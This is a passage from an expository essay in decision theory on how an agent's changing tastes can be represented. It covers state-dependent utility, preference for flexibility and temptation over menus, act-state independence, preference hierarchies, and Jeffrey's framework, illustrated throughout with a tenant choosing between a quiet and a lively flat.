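People sometimes choose between states, because they can affect which one comes about. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. His choice changes his chances of a long life, so we can learn something from it about how he compares living with dying.

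Drèze built a theory on cases like this. *Espérance morale avec risque moral* considers an agent who, along with an act, chooses a strategy that nobody else observes and that may influence events. Economists call this moral hazard. One of Drèze's examples is an archer who stands to win $100 if he misses a target. He may miss on purpose, so taking the bet does not show that he thinks he is a poor shot. But if we knew he was trying to miss, we would know that he prefers missing with the money to hitting the target without it. An ordinary choice between acts cannot reveal this kind of comparison between two states.

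Nobody sees the strategy, so Drèze uses the agent's preferences about timing as a sign of it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two acts the agent gets. Under a standard axiom, the agent does not care whether the toss comes before or after the true state is known. But if the toss decides whether an archer is paid for a hit or for a miss, he would want it made before he shoots, so he knows which to aim for. Drèze weakens the axiom to allow this preference.

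In the resulting theory, the agent chooses from the set of probability distributions that their efforts can bring about. Drèze and Rustichini prove in *State-dependent utility and decision theory* that choices identify this set uniquely if it is full-dimensional, meaning that the agent can shift the probabilities in every direction. Ana's problem has only two states, so it would be enough if she could make a flip somewhat more or less likely, for example by accepting or refusing invitations. If she has no influence over her taste, the set contains a single distribution, her choices do not identify it, and we again have to ask hypothetical questions.

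The method therefore requires agents to have influence over the states, which Savage's theory rules out. Baccelli objects that the method is no use for Mr. Smith, who can do nothing about the operation. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he also concludes that if agents' utilities depend on the state, their influence over events is not in general enough to identify their beliefs.

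## Can an agent's choices today reveal the tastes it expects to have?

So far we have supposed that Ana has two possible future tastes and asked how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who only watched her sign leases would not know which tastes she had in mind. The economist David Kreps found a way to infer them from her choices, instead of writing them into the states beforehand. In his approach, she chooses today between sets of options, and later picks one option from the set she chose.

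### Paying to keep options open

Suppose the landlord also offers a contract that lets Ana decide next year which flat to take. She will take whichever she then prefers, so the contract is worth 9.7 to her, the same as the earlier flexible lease. Committing to the quiet flat is worth 7.6, so flexibility is worth 2.1 to her, which is the 0.3 probability of a flip times the 7 she gains by switching flats if it happens.

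Economists call a set of options like this a menu. Ana prefers the menu with both flats to one with only the quiet flat or only the lively one. If she knew which flat she would want next year, having the choice would be worth exactly as much to her as having that flat alone, so she would not prefer the larger menu to both of the smaller ones. Her preference suggests that she is unsure what she will want.

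Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered an agent with a complete and transitive ranking of all menus drawn from a finite list of options. He imposed two conditions. First, adding options never makes a menu worse. Second, if adding certain options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains the original doesn't improve that one either. For example, if Ana gains nothing when the landlord adds a flat on the ring road to the quiet and lively flats, she also gains nothing from it when a garden flat is available too. This makes sense if, whatever her taste turns out to be, she will like the quiet or the lively flat at least as much as the one on the ring road.

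Kreps proved that an agent who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

V(A) = Σ max U(b, s), summed over all the tastes s, where the maximum is over the options b in menu A.

Here U(b, s) is the utility of option b under taste s, with the probability of s already included. If Ana's taste stays the same, U is 7 for the quiet flat and 2.8 for the lively one. If it flips, U is 0.6 for the quiet flat and 2.7 for the lively one. The menu with both flats is worth 7 + 2.7 = 9.7, as before.

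The agent's subjective state space is the set of possible later preferences that we infer in this way. Ana ranks only contracts that a landlord could offer, whereas Savage's framework would also require her to rank an act that gives her "a quiet flat while liking quiet" in a state where she likes company. We can still use Savage's states for other kinds of uncertainty, as Nehring (1999) did by studying acts that assign a menu to each state.

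However, a subjective state is just a later preference, which may be derived. Ana could also value the flexible contract at exactly 9.7 if her tastes were certain to stay the same but she might learn that her friends were moving to the lively street. So wanting flexibility is not by itself evidence that someone expects her tastes to change.

### Which tastes does the agent expect?

Kreps's formula also leaves open which later preferences the agent expects. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with three options, which we can take to be a quiet flat, a lively flat and a garden flat. A tenant prefers any longer menu to any shorter one and is indifferent between menus of the same length. We can describe him as expecting to have one favourite flat and not to care about the other two, or as expecting to rank all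 three without ties:

| | One favourite: three possible tastes | No ties: three possible tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet flat | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Lively flat | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Garden flat | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

If he will have one favourite and like the other two flats equally, each flat alone is worth 4, each pair 5 and all three together 6. If he will rank the three flats without ties, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both descriptions fit his ranking of menus, but they have no taste in common. He may also not expect his taste to vary at all. Kraus and Sagi (2002), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, object that Kreps's theory allows for an agent who simply likes longer menus, whatever is on them.

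Dekel and colleagues can tell the two descriptions apart by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose the tenant can have either the quiet flat or a coin toss between the lively flat and the garden flat, and we offer to add a coin toss between the quiet flat and the lively flat. If he will have one favourite, the new toss is never better than what he already has, and the menu is worth 5 with or without it. If he will have no ties, he may value the lively flat at 2, the quiet flat at 1 and the garden flat at 0. The new toss would then be worth 1.5 and his other options only 1 each. Adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, so he should be willing to pay for it.

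This calculation assumes that he will value a toss at the average of its two outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Dekel and colleagues proved that if every later taste obeys expected utility theory and there are finitely many of them, the agent's ranking of menus determines the set of tastes uniquely. Apart from standard technical conditions, the only requirement is a mild one, that the agent is indifferent to being allowed to pick from a menu at random. The result is a large improvement on Kreps's, and it also lets us compare people. If one person values every addition to a menu that another person values, the first person's subjective state space includes every taste that makes the second want flexibility.

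But the set of tastes is unique only among sets whose tastes all fit expected utility theory. Dekel and colleagues mention an agent who knows exactly what she will want, but whose one later taste violates that theory in a certain way. Their method can describe her as having several possible tastes. They also proved that, under stronger conditions, no other description of an agent who never prefers a shorter menu uses fewer tastes. The original conditions for that result, and for the version of their theory that adds up values across tastes, were not sufficient, so a corrigendum by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) strengthened them.

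### How likely does the agent think they are?

Adding lotteries to the menus doesn't make the probabilities of Ana's tastes unique, because her choices still reveal only the products of probability and utility. Dekel and colleagues suggest using money as a common unit, since a man planning a dinner may know how much he will value his money even if he doesn't know what he will feel like eating. That assumption may be reasonable for dinner, but it is less reasonable for a change of taste that affects how Ana lives.

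*Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski 2009) instead lets the choice of menu depend on news. In the published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the news may change how likely each taste is, but not its utilities. Suppose Ana may join a sociable team at work, and we know she thinks this as likely as not. Her taste flips with probability 0.5 if she joins and 0.1 if she doesn't. From her choices among contracts that depend on the news, we can learn how much having the better flat contributes under each taste. If she joins, it contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3 if her taste stays the same and 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 if it flips. If she doesn't, it contributes 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Dividing these contributions by the gaps in utility between the flats gives the probabilities, and only gaps of 6 and 7 make the probabilities add up to 1 in both cases. The method works only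 if joining the team would not also change how much she cares about her flat.

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) uses the agent's later choices from the menu. If Ana, or someone just like her, faced the same choice many times and took the lively flat 30 percent of the time, that would suggest a 0.3 probability of a flip. Later choices alone can't show how much the flat matters under each taste, and menu choices alone can't separate this from the probabilities. With both kinds of data, we can divide the 2.1 that Ana will pay for flexibility by 0.3 and find that switching flats after a flip is worth 7 to her.

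Two conditions connect choices between menus with choices from them. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that option. Conversely, if she sometimes chooses an option, adding it must make the menu strictly better, unless she chose it only to break a tie. Ahn and Sarver proved that, if there are finitely many tastes and each kind of choice fits its own standard model, these conditions hold exactly when one set of tastes, probabilities and utilities explains both kinds of choice. The probabilities are then unique, as are the utility differences between options, up to the unit of measurement.

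Ana's choices do not determine the level of her utility under each taste. If we added 100 to both of her utilities for the case where her taste flips, the value of every menu would rise by 30 and none of her choices would change. We can learn from her choices that the right flat matters slightly more to her if she likes company (7) than if she likes quiet (6), but not whether she would be better off liking company. Karni and Schmeidler could answer that question because they asked her to compare having a flat with one taste to having a flat with the other.

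The inferred probability may also differ from Ana's own belief. Suppose she thinks a flip has a probability of only 0.1 but would gain 21 by switching flats. She would still pay 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 for flexibility. If she then took the lively flat 30 percent of the time, Ahn and Sarver's method would assign her a belief of 0.3 and a gain of 7. The method assumes that she is right about the odds, so it can't test whether she is.

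It can, however, show that she overlooked a taste altogether. If Ana would pay nothing for the flexible contract but sometimes took the lively flat when she had the choice, Ahn and Sarver would conclude that she hadn't anticipated liking company. They admit she would presumably learn from this and start paying for flexibility, which makes it hard to collect enough data. If she instead paid for options she never used, she might value freedom of choice for its own sake.

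In an experiment, Dean and McNeill (2014) let people choose between menus of work contracts and then choose how hard to work. Of these people, 48 percent strictly preferred flexibility. Those who paid to include an option were also more likely to use it, as Dean and McNeill expected from Ahn and Sarver's model. This is good evidence that people want flexibility partly because they expect to use it, but weaker evidence that the frequencies of their choices measure the probabilities of their tastes. When Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same question several times in a row, and told them so, a large majority still varied their answers. It seems unlikely that so many people's tastes changed between repetitions. Other explanations that theorists have offered include noise and a liking for mixtures (Adeney, 2026).

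### Paying to remove an option

People also sometimes prefer to have fewer options. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that the hamburger isn't available. This choice violates Kreps's condition that adding options never makes a menu worse.

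Gul and Pesendorfer replace it with a condition they call Set Betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. Together with standard conditions, this gives the formula

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where each maximum is over the options in A.

Here u is the value of a meal when the agent has no other choice, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. Committing to the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and committing to the hamburger is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. If both are on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian dish, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. It is worth 3 less than committing to the vegetarian dish because resisting the hamburger takes self-control. If the hamburger's v were 8, she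 would choose it, because 4 + 8 is more than 10, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4.

According to Gul and Pesendorfer, this agent's preferences do not change between morning and lunchtime. She prefers all along to eat the vegetarian dish without temptation. They contrast her with the agent in the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 theory, who wants something different later and restricts his options to control his future self. The two theories agree about someone who always gives in to temptation. But only Gul and Pesendorfer's theory allows for someone who pays to remove a hamburger she would not have eaten, because Strotz's agent cares only about what he will end up choosing.

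If Ana would rather commit to the quiet flat than to the lively one, there are four simple patterns:

| How Ana ranks the menu with both flats | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|
| Equal to the quiet flat alone | She is sure that she will choose the quiet flat |
| Better than either flat alone | She is unsure which flat she will want |
| Worse than the quiet flat alone, better than the lively flat alone | The lively flat will tempt her, but she expects to resist |
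| Worse than the quiet flat alone, equal to the lively flat alone | She expects to choose the lively flat, and disapproves now |

In the last case we can't tell from her choices whether she expects a new taste or an overwhelming temptation. Whether she should commit herself against a taste she expects to have is a separate question.

Dekel and colleagues point out in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that someone who might crave either sweet or salty snacks may find a menu with both worse than a menu with only one of them, which violates Set Betweenness. A person can also be tempted while unsure what is best for her, a case Stovall models in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (2013).

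### Tastes that the agent does not cause

All these methods detect only tastes that the agent takes into account when she chooses a menu. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether she consciously foresees them or only behaves as if she did. Ahn and Sarver's method can detect a taste that she overlooked, but only after she has acted on it.

In Kreps's formula and in Ahn and Sarver's, the probabilities and utilities are also the same for every menu, so the agent's choice of menu can't make a taste more or less likely. Suppose that if Ana committed to the quiet flat, she would spend the year turning down invitations, and the probability of a flip would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Committing would then be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, only 0.5 less than the flexible contract, which would still be worth 9.7. If we knew that switching flats after a flip was worth 7 to her, we would divide 0.5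 by 7 and infer a flip probability of about 0.07, when the probability is actually 0.1 if she commits and 0.3 if she signs the flexible contract.

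## What if the agent's own act changes its preferences?

Suppose that a year on the lively street would make Ana like company with probability 0.8, while a year in the quiet flat would do so with probability 0.1. Her utilities are the same as before, so the two leases come out as follows:

Quiet flat: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

Lively flat: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.0

Ana should sign for the quiet flat. But these two lines use different probabilities for the same event, a flip in her taste. Savage's formula allows only one, and no single probability gives both 9.2 and 8.0. Using 0.1 in both lines lowers the lively flat's value to 4.5, while using 0.8 in both lowers the quiet flat's value to 3.6, so that she should take the lively one.

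### Why Savage needs act-state independence

Savage's theory requires that the agent's choice not alter how likely the states are, a condition called act-state independence. We can't drop this condition and keep the axioms because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sure-thing principle (P2) is reasonable only if the condition holds.

To see why, suppose that under both leases the landlord will move any tenant who comes to like company into the same flat above the market hall. The leases now differ only in what Ana gets if her taste stays the same. If the market flat is worth 9 to her, the quiet lease is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 and the lively lease 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8. Then the landlord adds a roof terrace, and the market flat becomes worth 15. The quiet lease is now worth 10.5 and the lively lease 12.8, so Ana's preference reverses. P2 forbids this reversal,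 because the leases still give her the same thing if her taste flips. But the reversal is reasonable, because the lively lease gives her a better chance of getting the flat with the terrace.

Ignoring the dependence can also lead to bad advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. She cares how long she lives, so life span is a natural way to divide the states. Suppose a long life is worth 11 to her if she smokes and 10 if she quits, and a short life is worth 3 and 2 respectively. Smoking is better by 1 in both states, so under Savage's axioms she should smoke. But if smoking raises the probability of a short life from 0.2 to 0.5, smoking has an expected value of 7 and quitting 8.4.

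One response is to let the probabilities of states depend on the act, as Richard Jeffrey did in his rival to Savage's theory. A defender of Savage can instead look for states whose probabilities don't depend on the act.

### States that say what each act would do

The smoker's states could describe how her body would react to smoking, instead of how long she will live. Her choice affects her life span, but it doesn't affect what smoking would do to her. In the same way, Ana's states can say which taste each flat would give her:

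| What the flats would do to Ana's taste | Probability | Value of quiet flat | Value of lively flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither would flip it | 0.18 | 10 | 4 |
| Only the lively flat would flip it | 0.72 | 10 | 9 |
| Only the quiet flat would flip it | 0.02 | 2 | 4 |
| Either would flip it | 0.08 | 2 | 9 |

The quiet flat is worth (0.18 + 0.72) × 10 + (0.02 + 0.08) × 2 = 9.2, and the lively flat is worth (0.18 + 0.02) × 4 + (0.72 + 0.08) × 9 = 8.0, as before. Both calculations now use the same four probabilities. Ana's signature affects which taste she ends up with, but not which row of the table is true.

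In general, a state on this approach is a function that assigns a result to every act. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn described states in this way, as did David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker, and Edi Karni discussed the idea in a 2016 note, *States of Nature and the Nature of States*. We can avoid circularity, even though Savage defined acts as functions from states to consequences, because we can describe Ana's two leases without mentioning states. We first construct the four states from the leases and the two tastes, then treat each lease as a function from states to consequences.

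The probabilities in the table are less secure than the values of the leases. We got 0.72 by multiplying 0.9 by 0.8, which assumes that how one flat would affect Ana is independent of how the other would. That is doubtful, because if she would come to like company even in the quiet flat, she would presumably come to like it on the lively street too. The four probabilities would then be 0.2, 0.7, 0 and 0.1. The leases would still be worth 9.2 and 8.0, so Ana can choose between them without knowing which probabilities are right. But Savage's agent also ranks bets on single rows of the table, and that ranking depends on the probabilities. Nobody could ever confirm that Ana had won a bet on the second row, because she will live in only one of the flats and never learn how the other would have affected her.

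The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further objection. Savage derived a person's beliefs from her preferences, but to construct states that are independent of her acts, we must already know which things she believes to be independent of them. If Ana thought her taste would develop the same way wherever she lived, the original two states would have been enough.

A defender could reply that we should always use the larger set of states, since Ana can give the second and third rows a probability of zero if she thinks the flats make no difference. This seems right, but we must still assume that her choice is no evidence about which row is true. Suppose Ana notices that she is drawn to the lively lease and takes this as a sign that she is the kind of person who would come to like company there. Her probabilities for the four rows then depend on which lease she signs, although the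 lease does not cause any of the rows to be true.

### How many acts there are to rank

With k possible tastes and n acts, there are kⁿ states, one for each way of assigning a taste to every act. Ten flats and two tastes give 1,024 states, and ten flats and three tastes give 59,049.

The number of acts in Savage's sense grows even faster. Ana has only two leases to choose from. But if each consequence again names both a flat and a taste, there are four consequences and four states, so she must rank 4⁴ = 256 functions from states to consequences. Only 16 of them give every state a consequence that fits it, and the other 240 are contradictory.

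Now suppose Ana's taste also depends on whether she accepts invitations. She then has four acts instead of two, since she can accept or refuse invitations in either flat. That gives 2⁴ = 16 states and, with the same four consequences, 4¹⁶ functions, or about 4.3 billion.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) later drew attention to this drawback in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*. They point out that if the states allow for every possible causal relationship, the set of conceivable acts is larger than the set of available ones "by two orders of magnitude". The invitations example shows that this can't mean a factor of 100. It seems to mean two exponentiations, one to get the states from the available acts and another to get the conceivable acts from the states. They say that the vast majority of pairs of conceivable acts cannot be compared, and conclude that giving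 up completeness may be less of a loss than economists often assume.

Gilboa and colleagues also note that inferring beliefs from choices requires the agent to compare every pair of acts over the same state space, with the true state unchanged from one choice to the next. This is especially hard to arrange for Ana, because once she has spent a year on the lively street, we can't offer her the two leases again under the original conditions. The year may have changed how she would react to either flat. Gilboa and colleagues think Savage's axioms are more compelling for states that a problem naturally presents than for states that a theorist constructs. Ana's case supports this view. We can reasonably ask her to be consistent about two flats, but it is much less clear why she should have any view about the 240 contradictory acts. If she has none, Savage's theorem no longer gives us her probabilities,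 and we have to ask her for the 0.8 and the 0.1.

### Why no state space holds every ranking

So far, we have described Ana's tastes with simple labels, "likes quiet" or "likes company". But next year she may also have preferences about contracts, insurance policies and other acts whose results depend on the state. If a state must describe everything relevant, it should include her ranking of these acts too. Starting with two leases no longer avoids the circle, because the states contain rankings of all the acts, and the acts are functions from those same states.

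Suppose there are two states and two consequences. There are then four acts, and 75 ways to rank them if we allow ties. If each state contains one ranking, we need at least 75 states to include them all. But 75 states and two consequences give 2⁷⁵ acts, or about 4 × 10²², and there are far more ways to rank these. However many states we add, there will be more rankings than states.

Having infinitely many states doesn't help either. Suppose the two consequences are winning and losing. We can define a new act that, in each state whose ranking has a single favourite act, wins if that favourite loses there and loses if it wins. In all other states the new act loses. It differs from each of these favourites in the state where that act is the favourite, so it is not the single favourite in any state. A ranking that puts it alone at the top is therefore missing from the state space. The mathematician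 Georg Cantor used the same kind of argument to prove that every set has more subsets than members.

In *Preference structures had by no possible agent*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) adapts Cantor's proof to agents who rank situations, each consisting of a possible world and a person in it. He constructs a ranking by comparing everyone's situation with his own actual one. If a person prefers her own situation to his, the ranking puts his above hers, and otherwise it puts hers above his. Every possible agent, except Pruss as he actually is, therefore disagrees with the ranking about at least one pair of situations. He concludes that no possible agent has the preferences in this ranking.

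The argument rules out only a fixed state space that contains every ranking of every act defined on it. Theorists construct the missing rankings to disagree with every ranking on a list, and it is hard to think of a reason why Ana would come to have such a ranking. A theorist can still try to exclude some rankings or acts and keep all those that matter.

### Hierarchies of preferences

Economists faced the same problem in game theory, where each player is uncertain about the others' preferences. They usually solved it by assuming that everyone maximises expected utility and knows everyone's utilities, so that only beliefs remain uncertain. A state could then list what a player believes about the facts, what she believes about others' beliefs, and so on. That assumption would not help with Ana, because her utilities are what is uncertain.

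In *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities*, Epstein and Wang (1996) replaced the beliefs in this construction with preferences. They were mainly interested in games, but they also applied their version to a single person who is unsure of her own preferences. They acknowledged that economists rarely assume such uncertainty, and cited Kreps's work on flexibility as a case where the assumption had been useful.

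We can build such a hierarchy for Ana one level at a time. Suppose she is unsure of only one outside fact, whether her friends will stay in town, and there are just two consequences, a quiet flat and a lively one. The lowest level has two states. At the next level, a state also includes her ranking of the four acts that assign a flat to each of these states. There are 75 possible rankings, so this level has 2 × 75 = 150 states. These states allow new acts, such as a lease that gives her the lively flat only if she would prefer it when her friends stay. A state at the third level also includes her ranking of these new acts, and the process continues without end.

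Epstein and Wang let a complete state be the whole infinite sequence. The rankings at different levels have to agree about any act that appears in both. They proved that, under certain restrictions, such a sequence also determines a ranking of the acts that depend on complete states, so no further level is needed. If Ω is the set of outside facts, T is the set of complete descriptions of Ana's preferences, and P(X) is the set of permitted rankings of acts defined on X, then each description in T corresponds to exactly one ranking in P(Ω × T), and vice versa.

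This is compatible with the counting argument, and the reason is easiest to see in a later version of the construction. *Subjective expected utility in games* (Di Tillio, 2008) allows only finitely many outside facts and consequences, and only acts whose results depend on finitely many levels of the hierarchy. We can list all such acts and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A ranking is then a set of yes-or-no answers to questions such as "is act 5 at least as good as act 12?", which we can write as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. There are as many complete states as sequences of this kind, so there are enough states for all the rankings. The act from Cantor's argument, which does the opposite of each state's favourite, is not on the list because its result depends on infinitely many levels at once.

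Di Tillio points out that his theorem needs this restriction and would fail if he let acts depend on a larger class of events about preferences. The restriction seems a small loss, because no lease Ana is offered will depend on infinitely many levels of her preferences about her preferences.

### What the restrictions leave out

Epstein and Wang did not assume Savage's axioms P2 or P4, and their agent need not have probabilities. They concluded that describing choices by states and acts is separate from most of Savage's axioms. However, the consequences in their model are numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent must consider one act at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a number in every state. Each act must also be as good as receiving one particular number for certain. The remaining conditions are technical and ensure that simpler acts can approximate more complicated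 ones.

Everyone in their construction therefore ranks the sure consequences in the same way, with higher numbers always better. People can differ in their beliefs and in how they feel about uncertainty, but not in whether they prefer a quiet flat to a lively one. This assumption is reasonable if the numbers are sums of money, but it rules out the change of taste that we wanted to represent in Ana's case.

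Di Tillio's construction does better here. He requires only that a ranking be transitive and that every act be at least as good as itself, so the ranking can be incomplete. A person can be uncertain whether someone prefers one consequence to another, and the states she is unsure about include her own preferences. For example, Ana can prefer quiet in one state and company in another.

He also shows that if a person's ranking meets Savage's axioms, the hierarchy determines her utilities and her beliefs at every level. This result doesn't apply to Ana if she wants next year's flat to suit next year's taste, because her ranking then violates P3. Di Tillio's weaker conditions permit such a ranking, but we again can't infer her probabilities from it.

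Later work has relaxed the restrictions further. Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee (2016), in *Universal interactive preferences*, prove that a state space of this kind exists under more general conditions than Epstein and Wang's. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, build hierarchies from choice functions, which specify what a person would choose from each set of options. They show that Di Tillio's space fits inside theirs.

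None of these hierarchies was designed for an agent who changes her own preferences. In the single-person version, a state describes what Ana's preferences are, not what each lease would make them. Di Tillio's construction already covers games with several players, so it looks possible to adapt it by treating Ana after a year in the quiet flat and Ana after a year in the lively flat as two players. Each state would then contain a complete ranking for each of them, like the rows of the earlier table. But only one of them will ever exist, so the earlier difficulty about bets that nobody can settle would remain.

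### Choosing a taste directly

Ana can only influence her taste, but some philosophers have asked what choosing a taste would involve. Pivato (2024), in *Universal recursive preference structures*, models this choice. An agent can be of various types, and each type ranks pairs consisting of a type to be and an outcome to get. An Ana who likes quiet might prefer "like quiet and live in the quiet flat" to "like company and live in the lively flat", and prefer that to "like quiet and live in the lively flat". She therefore has preferences about her own preferences.

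Pivato calls the agent fully autonomous if every possible ranking of these pairs belongs to some type. This is impossible in general because there are more rankings than types. With two types and two flats, for example, there are four pairs, which we can rank in 24 ways even without ties.

Pivato avoids the problem by allowing infinitely many types and requiring the rankings to be continuous. If a type prefers one pair to another, it must still do so after any small enough change to either pair or both. This rules out rankings that switch back and forth between almost identical types, as a ranking built by Cantor's method may do. The rankings can still be incomplete. Pivato proves that, under these conditions, full autonomy is possible and there is a universal structure in which every other structure of this kind has an image. Even if Ana has only two flats to choose from, the universal structure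 contains as many types as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

Continuity seems a reasonable restriction if tastes vary by degrees, as a liking for company does. It is less natural for a sudden conversion, unless we treat the person before and after as two types that are far apart.

Pivato calls a pair recursively optimal if the type in the pair ranks no other pair above it. Suppose Ana would rather keep whichever taste she has and live in the flat that suits it. Then "like quiet and live in the quiet flat" and "like company and live in the lively flat" are both recursively optimal. Pivato notes that two optimal pairs can conflict this way, with each type preferring its own pair. A state space can include both tastes and both rankings without determining which ranking Ana should use when she signs the lease.

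## Does Jeffrey's theory, which has no separate states, represent change better?

Ana's future taste caused trouble in Savage's theory because it belonged both to the state of the world and to the consequence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the division between states and consequences. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), everything an agent believes or wants is a proposition, something that can be true or false. "It will rain", "I sign the lively lease" and "next year I will like company" are all propositions. Ana can give each a probability and a desirability, which is how much she values its being true.

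### Probability and desirability

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if X and Y are in it, so are "X and Y", "X or Y" and "not X". Write p for probability and v for desirability. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

v(X or Y) = [p(X) · v(X) + p(Y) · v(Y)] / [p(X) + p(Y)].

The desirability of a proposition is therefore an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. "I sign the quiet lease" could be true with Ana's taste unchanged or flipped. If a flip again has a probability of 0.1 in the quiet flat and 0.8 in the lively one, the formula gives the quiet lease a desirability of 9.2 and the lively lease 8.0, the same values as before. Jeffrey's formula needs only these two conditional probabilities, whereas in Savage's theory we needed four states describing what each flat would do to her.

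Jeffrey's theory also eliminates the contradictory acts. Two leases and two tastes give four combinations, from which we can form 15 propositions besides the contradiction. In Savage's theory, Ana had to rank 256 functions, 240 of them contradictory. She can now also have a preference about "I will come to like company", which is an event in Savage's theory and so isn't something she ranks.

Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that we can derive p and v from a ranking of propositions. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) sets out the conditions. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy an axiom called averaging, which applies when X and Y cannot both be true. If the agent prefers X to Y, she must rank "X or Y" between them. If she is indifferent between X and Y, she must also be indifferent between each of them and "X or Y".

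Another axiom, impartiality, lets us use preferences to compare probabilities, as Savage does with bets. Suppose X and Y are equally desirable, Z is better, and no two of them can be true together. If X is more probable than Y, "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z", because X has more weight in the average. So if Ana is indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", X and Y must be equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer whichever Z we use. Bolker's theorem does need far more than 15 propositions, because it assumes that every proposition can be made more specific, without end. So Jeffrey's agent also has infinitely many things to rank, but none of them is contradictory.

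Desirability measures how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true, which can differ from how good it would be to make it true. Suppose Ana's lease has no effect on her taste, but people who are about to become sociable tend to choose lively streets. The probability of a flip could still be 0.8 given that she signs the lively lease and 0.1 given that she signs the quiet one, so the desirabilities would still be 8.0 and 9.2. Evidential decision theory recommends the most desirable act, which is signing the quiet lease. Causal decision theory counts only what her signature would bring about. If she thinks a flip has a probability of 0.5 overall, the quiet flat is worth 6 and the lively flat 6.5, so causal decision theory recommends the lively lease. We can state both rules in Jeffrey's framework, so adopting it does not settle which is right.

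### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes a general case for Jeffrey's framework over Savage's. It proposes two requirements for any model of an agent who is part of the world. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself. Austerity requires it to include only events she thinks are possible.

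Savage's theory gives Ana no probability for "I sign the lively lease", because acts are not events. She must also rank acts that link events in ways she considers impossible, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent never has to consider such an act. Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it does without gambles and all other causal ideas.

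One commenter replied that Savage's theory can be rich too if we stretch its terms, so that an action is anything the agent ranks and a state is whatever combines with the action to give a consequence. This is right about richness, and we stretched the terms this way when we put Ana's tastes into the states. But it makes austerity harder to achieve, because each added detail gives the agent more impossible acts to rank. The commenter is also right that Jeffrey's theory requires a more structured set of preferences, since Ana must rank news as well as acts.

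Austerity also has a drawback. Once Ana is certain that she has spent the year in the quiet flat, a strictly austere model no longer includes "I spent the year in the lively flat", so she cannot use it to ask whether the lively street would have changed her. According to a reply under the post, thoughts like "I should have chosen the other one" are often really lessons for similar future choices. That seems true of many regrets, but Ana might want to know what she would have become even if she never has to choose a flat again.

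The counting argument against a state space that contains every ranking also applies to Jeffrey's framework. Any algebra has more rankings of its propositions than it has propositions, so it cannot contain a separate proposition for each ranking. But richness requires only the propositions that Ana can consider, and she can't consider most of these rankings.

### Three models of revision

So far we have treated Ana's future taste as something she has beliefs about, and the numbers in v as her present desirabilities. To represent the change itself, we need a rule that takes us from her old p and v to a new pair, q and w. Bradley offers three in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. The first lets only the agent's information change, the second also lets her prior beliefs change, and the third lets her fundamental desires change too. Only the first two are compatible with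 Stigler and Becker's thesis that tastes are fixed.

The first model is classical conditioning. When an agent becomes certain of a proposition A, the attitudes she had on the supposition that A is true become her actual attitudes. For example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if there will be fish and red wine if there will be meat. He phones his hosts, learns that they are serving fish, and brings white. If T is a logical truth, the rule is

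q(X) = p(X given A)

w(X) = v(X and A) − v(A) + v(T).

We can set v(T), the value of a logical truth, to zero, since a logical truth is never news. The rule is correct if the agent's attitudes conditional on A stay the same, a condition Bradley calls rigidity. Rigidity can fail when the way someone learns something affects him apart from what he learns. For example, someone who learns there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it will probably change more of his attitudes than the information alone would justify.

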